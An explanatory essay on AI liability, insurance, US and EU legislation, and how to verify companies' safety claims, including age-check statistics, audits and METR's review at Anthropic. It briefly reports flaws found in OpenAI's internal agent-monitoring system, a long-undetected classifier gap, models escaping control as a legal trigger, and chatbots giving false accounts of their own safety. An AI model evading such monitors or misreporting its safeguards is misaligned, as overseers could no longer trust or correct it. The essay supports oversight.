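Lerner (2026) reported in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* that some insurers have begun to sell cover that explicitly names AI. Armilla, a Toronto company, began offering one such policy in April 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a customer's model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than in the test. For example, it might pay out if a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly at the start and 85% a year later.

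An insurer covering an AI agent needs to know which systems the agent can reach, which actions require approval, how the company tested it and what has already gone wrong. A company that gives false answers risks losing its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, an extra login check, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An AI company that exaggerates its monitoring on an application could likewise find itself uninsured just after an accident.

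Whether insurance improves safety depends largely on how the insurer sets the premium, as Shavell's model predicts. Suppose a developer could pay $3 million a year for staff to review dangerous conversations. If its insurer charges $10 million whether or not it hires them, the premium gives the developer no reason to do so. If the insurer cuts the premium to $6 million after checking that the reviewers do their job, hiring them saves the developer $1 million. Insurers have little claims history for AI, so they can't yet be confident which controls justify a discount.

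An exclusion can also encourage care, because the company then has to pay for its own accidents, but this doesn't work if the company is judgment-proof. Even an insured company can have a financial reason to take care. California and Florida generally don't let a company insure itself against punitive damages for its own misconduct, so Tesla couldn't count on an insurer to pay the $200 million punitive part of the Florida award.

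### The liability shield that OpenAI backed

A statute can protect a company in ways a contract can't, because it also binds people who never agreed to it. In February 2026, an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have shielded developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield would have applied only if the model contributed to the harm through a weapon of mass destruction, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

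To qualify for the bill's liability shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report on the release. The developer kept the shield unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness alone would not have made it liable. The developer wrote its own protocol, and the bill didn't clearly require it to keep following that protocol after release.

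Under the threshold, a careless developer whose model helped someone make a chemical weapon could have faced lawsuits if 99 people were seriously hurt, but not if 100 were.

OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card." There is an economic argument for shielding developers from liability. No developer could pay the full damages from a large enough catastrophe, so regulation might do more than the threat of liability to prevent one. But SB 3444 offered very weak regulation in exchange for the shield. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically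 doesn't depend on the company's state of mind.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." It said it had been silent on that provision and had backed the bill because it would contribute to consistent safety rules. That explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the bill's main purpose and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI," as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported. Still, OpenAI gave up a position that would have benefited it greatly. The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

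OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Munis reported that an early version would also have made developers liable for severe emotional distress, injury or death that their models caused to a child.

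### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, six months after Anthropic criticized OpenAI over Illinois's SB 3444, Politico embarrassed Anthropic by publishing a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft mainly concerned who could stop a dangerous model, unlike SB 3444, which dealt with who could collect damages after a disaster.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a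 model. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). This is a serious flaw, though the court would already have found an imminent catastrophic risk by then. The requirement that a risk be imminent may be a worse flaw, because a regulator can see that a model explains how to make a virus without knowing whether anybody plans to make one this month.

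Under the draft, developers would have to hire outside evaluators, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would set standards for evaluators. He also said Anthropic's version had better provisions on security, escaped models and AI that speeds up AI research.

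After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because a government that can ban a model on its own can use that power against a company it dislikes. But judicial review doesn't require such a high threshold, since Congress could let regulators act quickly and give companies a fast appeal.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legislative language and didn't include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. That seems right, since a company's opening offer in Congress rarely gets stricter in negotiation.

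### Bills that would extend liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product. It would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. A court hearing a case like Garcia's would no longer have to decide whether the chatbot was a product, though the developer could still raise a First Amendment defense.

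Illinois legislators introduced a similar state bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, in February 2026. A company that deploys another developer's system would share the developer's liability if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. A bank that only adds its logo to a chatbot would presumably be less likely to share liability than one that retrains the chatbot to be more persuasive.

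The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, addresses harm from agents more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim because it could sue without showing that anyone had told the agents to attack it. The draft had one Republican backer in early December.

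Broader liability could keep useful products off the market. A developer would pay for the harm its medical chatbot does but collect only part of the benefit to people who get good advice from it without seeing a doctor. A small developer might also struggle to find an insurer. These drawbacks are easier to justify when the victim is an outsider, such as Hugging Face, than when the victim is an adult who knowingly accepted the risk.

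### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has chosen to extend liability. Its new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability and expressly treats software as a product. It will cover products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, including labels and instructions, as well as its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. Advertising a chatbot as safe for teenagers therefore raises the level of safety it must provide for them. Under the directive's preamble, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so Microsoft couldn't rely on the word "entertainment" if it could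 foresee that people would use Copilot for serious tasks.

The directive also helps plaintiffs obtain evidence. Once a plaintiff has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the plaintiff shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. American plaintiffs can already demand internal documents, but plaintiffs in much of Europe have had difficulty getting them. A family suing over a chatbot would struggle to explain its design without the company's help.

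Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to an injured person, so a $100 cap would be worthless against a European with a valid claim. But the directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and physical injury
- psychological harm that a doctor would recognize
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work

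The directive wouldn't apply if an AI agent paid the wrong invoice or deleted a supplier's only copy of its designs. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude would need to show medically recognized harm, not just humiliation.

The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Developers can also argue, then, that a chatbot's harmful answer is information, while plaintiffs will blame the software that produced it. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defense in some circumstances. The defense may help a developer whose model fails in an entirely new way, but it is less likely to help with flattery and false answers, which are already well known.

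Member states have until December 9 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and in some cases the injured person could seek compensation from the government instead.

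## What evidence shows that controls match a company's claims

An insurer pricing an AI policy and a judge applying Europe's new liability rules both need to know whether a company's safety controls do what the company says. The company holds most of the evidence, which is hard to use unless it was collected with a particular claim in mind. A company can make a claim checkable by stating it precisely, naming the control that supports it, making someone responsible for that control, testing the control, recording every failure and override, and having an outsider check the result.

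### Testing "minors cannot use this mode"

A company's claim about its controls is hard to test when the wording is ambiguous. Suppose a company adds an erotic mode to its chatbot and tells parents, "Minors cannot use this mode." "Minors" might mean everyone under 18 or only children under 13, who have extra protection under American privacy law. "Cannot" might mean that the software blocks them or only that the terms of use forbid it. "This mode" might cover the phone app but not the website. Virginia's lawsuit against xAI depends partly on a gap of this kind, between X and the separate Grok app.

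A tester could disprove a narrower version: "From January to June, our age check blocked at least 95% of Americans under 18 who tried to open adult mode on our website or in our apps." Marketing departments would dislike publishing this version, but a company that can't fill in the percentage doesn't know whether the original sentence is true.

The company then has to name the controls that keep minors out. These might include software that estimates each user's age, an identity check for anyone the software flags, and a switch that keeps the mode off until the account passes. The switch is easy to forget, so a company can have an excellent age check and a new tablet app that doesn't use it. Naming the controls also reveals which ones exist only on paper. For example, a rule that minors need a parent's permission may reduce what the company owes, but it doesn't keep anyone out.

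Each control needs an owner who is accountable for it and can turn the mode off without asking the head of sales. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for anyone accountable for responsible AI. None of the four identified such a person among its staff, managers or board. A company may have good reasons not to publish an employee's name, but it could publish a job title, and an auditor should be able to get the name.

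Testing an age check is difficult because the company doesn't know its users' real ages. It could recruit several hundred teenagers, with their parents' consent, and have them use ordinary accounts for a few weeks before trying to open the mode. They should also try to open it from a parent's account and from a new one. Having adult employees pretend to be 15 would cost less, but it would mostly test whether the software recognizes adults' imitations of teenagers.

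The company should record each minor who got past the age check, how it found out and how long that took. It should also record deliberate overrides of the check. A support agent might approve an angry customer without seeing a passport, engineers might turn the check off during an outage, or a product manager might exempt 1% of accounts to see whether more people subscribe. Some of these decisions could be sensible, but testing the age-estimation software would not reveal any of them.

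Finally, an outsider should read the log of overrides and choose which accounts to examine. If the company chooses the accounts, the outsider can check the company's results for those accounts but can't tell whether it applied the same controls to others.

### Example 1: no failures in 3,000 tests

A company sends its chatbot 3,000 requests representative of real use, and its filter handles every one correctly. The company wants to say that the filter never fails.

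If a filter's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all 3,000 tests is (1 − p)^3000. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. It is even smaller at higher failure rates, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. When a filter passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

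A failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures in a million requests, and a popular chatbot can receive a million requests in minutes. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. The company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of ten failures in a million.

If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the upper limit would have risen only to about 0.16%. So a report of one failure is nearly as reassuring as a perfect score, and probably easier to believe.

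The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. A company that rewords the same ten questions 300 times each learns only how the model handles those ten questions. Tests of short, single requests also provide little evidence about a conversation that goes on for months, as Adam Raine's did. People trying to defeat the filter will choose requests that are likely to work, so their success rate could be far above 0.1%. The company has to test again whenever it updates the model, because the old result applies to the old version.

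### Example 2: an age check that is right 95% of the time

A service has 100 million accounts, and minors hold 5% of them. Its age check is right 95% of the time for adults and for minors.

| | Check says adult | Check says minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90.25 million | 4.75 million | 95 million |
| Minors | 250,000 | 4.75 million | 5 million |
| Total | 90.5 million | 9.5 million | 100 million |

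The check lets 250,000 minors into the adult mode. It also flags 9.5 million accounts as minors', and half of those belong to adults. Adults outnumber minors by 19 to one, so a small error rate among adults flags as many accounts as a high success rate among minors.

The company could truthfully advertise that its check is 95% accurate, or that 99.7% of the people allowed into adult mode are adults. The second figure sounds much better but describes the same check. The company couldn't truthfully say that minors cannot use the mode.

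The flagged adults will complain, and some will leave. A stricter check that caught 99% of minors but was right about only 85% of adults would let in 50,000 minors and flag 14.25 million adults. It would flag nearly 50 more adults for each additional minor it kept out. Many parents would accept that trade, but a manager with a subscription target might not, so the company should record who chose the setting and why.

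Real checks can be less accurate. At the 12% error rate once reported for OpenAI's age prediction, 600,000 minors in this example would get in. If 2% of the 4.75 million correctly flagged minors appealed and passed the identity check with an older brother's license, another 95,000 would enter the mode, and the age-estimation software's error rate wouldn't include them.

### What an advertiser must know before it makes a claim

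American law requires a company to have evidence for an objective advertising claim before publishing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) said in a policy statement that still sets out the rule that a company breaks the law if it makes such a claim without a "reasonable basis". The agency doesn't have to prove that the claim is false. The rule also covers what an advertisement implies, as long as the interpretation is reasonable.

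If a company's advertisement states a level of proof, as in "tests prove," the company must have at least that level of proof. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim, the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect. Under these factors, the claim about minors would need good support, because a false claim could expose children to sexual material and a trial with several hundred teenagers is cheap for a large developer.

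Evidence gathered after an advertisement runs doesn't cure the violation. A company that advertises in January and runs its first proper test in March has broken the rule even if the results are excellent, though the FTC may decide not to sue or may seek a narrower order. When a mode has just launched, nobody can have evidence of its operating effectiveness, meaning how well its controls work over a period of real use. The company can start by advertising only what it found in its trial, and make a stronger claim after six months if the records support it.

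The FTC applied the rule to AI in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. Random guessing would do about as well if half the samples were AI-written. Workado also said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The advertised figure may have been closer to the truth for student essays, but Workado sold the tool for a much wider range of uses.

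Workado settled with the FTC and must now have "competent and reliable" evidence for any claim about how well an AI detection tool works, keep that evidence, notify customers and send the agency four annual reports. It paid nothing under the proposed settlement, although future violations could bring civil penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. A company that considered only this case might decide to advertise first and look for evidence only if the FTC investigated. The state lawsuits against OpenAI and xAI, with penalties for each violation, are a bigger reason for caution.

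The FTC has since become more lenient in one respect. It had barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that, following a presidential order on AI, the agency reopened the case and lifted the ban, concluding that its complaint hadn't described a violation. But that complaint was about what customers might do with the tool, whereas Workado's case concerned its claims about its own product. The trade site Everything-PR (2026) reports that the agency resolved two more AI cases after dropping the Rytr order and proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy in July 2026.

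### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks eight kinds of evidence by how much they would help a parent find out whether minors can get into the adult mode. The ranking could be different for another claim.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can prove | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The company has a written rule | The company | Whether the rule is good and whether staff follow it |
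| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has an organized way of managing AI risks | The company pays a certifier | How often any particular control works |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Controls existed and had a suitable design on one date | The company pays an accounting firm | Everything after that date |
| Company test report | How the control performed in the company's own tests | The company | Tests it didn't run or didn't publish |
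| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Controls operated as described over several months | The company pays an accounting firm | Risks outside the agreed scope |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent passed an outside review and technical tests | The company pays the auditor | Attacks that nobody tried, and most products that aren't agents |
| Outside evaluation with internal access | Whether the company's own records support its claim | Donors, a government or the company | Whatever the company withholds |
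| Incident data | What happened to real users | The company or public agencies | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

Policy documents are the weakest evidence because a company can follow a bad rule perfectly, as Meta's approved standards allowing romantic chats with children illustrate. A company's report on its own risks is only slightly better. For example, X's reports to European regulators didn't mention Grok.

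ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A certifier checks that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems, then returns yearly during the certificate's usual three-year life. Certification is useful evidence of how the company manages its controls, but a company could hold the certificate while its age check missed a fifth of all minors. A detailed test report from the company itself would be more informative about the age check's accuracy, despite the conflict of interest.

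In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might find that the company had a sensibly designed age check on March 1. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 60 accounts from the first half of the year and look in the logs to see whether the check ran on each. If a support agent had waived it for one account, the auditor should record an exception. But the auditor would normally check only that the control ran, and might never learn whether the other 59 users were adults. The standard SOC 2 categories, such as security and privacy, don't include child safety, so a customer has to read the scope before relying on the report.

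The period matters because a gap in a control can go undetected for months. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content, that had lasted eleven months without the company noticing. The disclosure led it to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who read the classifier's plans during those months could easily have approved it, but regularly sending test requests through the live system would have given the auditor a better chance of finding the gap.

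AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. The startup behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. Auditors review an agent's controls, and testers try to make it leak data or take harmful actions. Arranging insurance gives the startup a reason to care whether certified agents cause accidents, though it also wants companies to buy certificates. The standard dates only from 2025, so there is little evidence yet on whether certified agents do less harm.

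Certificates help business customers who can't inspect every supplier, but they give a company less protection against a regulator. The FTC warns in its policy statement that approval from a self-regulation group won't automatically shield a company from prosecution.

Outside evaluators with internal access can test a control where it runs. The nonprofit METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed in July 2026 and earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs. A fuller check would include a second visit.

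Incident data is the best evidence when someone counts incidents reliably. Waymo can compare its crashes with police records, but no one keeps a public count of minors in adult chat modes, and a 15-year-old who gets in has no reason to report it. Unless someone regularly searches for underage users, parents can learn almost nothing from a company's low incident count.

### Company statements compared with chatbot answers

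Aaronson and Moreno tried to compare what developers say with what they do, using only information available to outsiders. They read the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, then asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company the same five questions about responsibility, self-harm, abuse and personal data.

The three sources often didn't match. The researchers found no self-harm policy on xAI's website, but Grok 4 responded that it followed a specific protocol "every single time" when a risk was genuine and imminent. OpenAI's models described different defaults for training future models on users' conversations. The older GPT-4o responded that the company didn't use conversations unless users opted in, while GPT-5 responded that the company might use them unless users opted out.

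Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that four companies aren't a representative sample, and that chatbots aren't designed to give verified information about themselves. Neither Grok's answer nor the absence of a policy on a website is good evidence of whether xAI has the protocol. The researchers concluded that Google and OpenAI did more than the other two to protect users, but couldn't tell whether those efforts worked.

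A chatbot's wrong answers about its own safety matter because a worried parent may well ask it whether it is safe. The company is then giving an account of its own safety that nobody there wrote or approved. Aaronson and Moreno mention a Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for misinformation from its chatbot. A developer could include questions about safety in its tests and check the chatbot's answers against the actual controls.

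### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) saw far more at Anthropic than Aaronson and Moreno could see from outside. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. AI that speeds up the development of new models could leave the company less time to find and fix their dangers. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training, staffing and AI use.

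Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its systems, which raised questions about METR's independence (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR relies on donations and took no payment for this work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These arrangements are better than having the company pay the evaluator, but METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill to get access again.

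*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR could therefore check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its records, but was less able to check the records themselves.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many standard tests of ability. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

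The result depended heavily on how METR calculated it. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed most of the current speedup to AI, perhaps 80%, but called that judgment very uncertain. It gave little weight to polls in which employees estimated with emoji reactions how much faster AI made them. Their average answer was 12 times, which may be honest, but someone who writes code 12 times faster can still wait a week for a training run.

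### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The figure of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used it as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

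In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2," according to Brinsa. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above 2 seemed "plausible." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

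The public sentence was literally accurate about that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, and Anthropic was cautious because it thought the estimate was probably too high. But most readers would have pictured a company some distance from its threshold, whereas the private report described one that might already have crossed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Giving the central estimate with a range would have been better still, because the measurement was much too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

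In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it disagreed about the threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the early-warning level.

Cotra concluded from METR's November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A few days before METR published the assessment, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have hastened that statement, but the earlier filing suggests that Anthropic was already close to making it.

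METR had been harsher about Anthropic's February report, which it said in a May review didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized the sample size and the way the questions were framed. It also noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. To its credit, Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't.

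### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It listed what it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research.

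This arrangement is much better than silent editing because readers know where the gaps are and that they matter. But readers still can't check the main conclusion, and METR said they had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. This would have directly tested whether the company's practice matched its claims, since a company can call safety a priority and give it very little computing power. Dropping the check doesn't show that the results would have embarrassed Anthropic. Future agreements could set the list of checks at the start and require the company to publish its reason for removing one.

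An evaluator who reads both the full and edited versions of a report can at least judge whether the cuts are misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both versions. But METR said that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, and that it hadn't reviewed whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

### Attackers, rivals and plaintiffs

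Companies object that publishing this kind of evidence helps people who want to harm them or their users. How much it helps attackers depends on which details are published. A teenager who learns that an age check considers when an account is active can chat during school hours to seem older, but learning that the check misses 5% of minors helps him very little. A company can usually publish the failure rate, the size of the test and its date, and show only an evaluator how the control works.

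The evaluator then has to keep those details secret. METR (2026) lists six levels of confidentiality in a description of its own precautions. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions can fail, but companies already trust accountants and outside lawyers with secrets of similar value.

Rivals are a more serious obstacle to disclosure. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, called the details commercially sensitive and acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The redactions also have a safety rationale, because publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the danger METR was studying. But a company can use the same reasoning to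 hide its most important evidence whenever that evidence concerns its most valuable work.

A government could read the full version without giving it to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the redactions were acceptable if they were needed to get the assessment at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the complete text. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions. A subpoena, or a legal duty to admit evaluators, would also help with that problem. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to admit anyone.

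Plaintiffs will use whatever a company discloses. If it publishes the figure of 250,000 minors, their lawyers will cite it prominently in their complaints and ask why the company launched the mode anyway. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against measuring the rate.

That advice is risky under the FTC's rule because a company that advertises the restriction without first measuring it has no reasonable basis for the claim. It is also risky in an injury case, because negligence covers dangers that a company should have known about. A company that published its 5% error rate, improved the check and kept records could argue that it took reasonable care and told parents the truth. It might still lose, especially if it waited a year to make a cheap improvement.

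A company that publishes its error rate is at a disadvantage to a competitor that doesn't, at least until somebody sues the competitor and obtains its records. Lawmakers could remove much of that disadvantage by requiring every company with an adult mode to measure the same error rate in the same way and publish it. Parents could then compare chatbots, and a 5% error rate would look bad only if other companies had achieved a much lower one, such as 1%.
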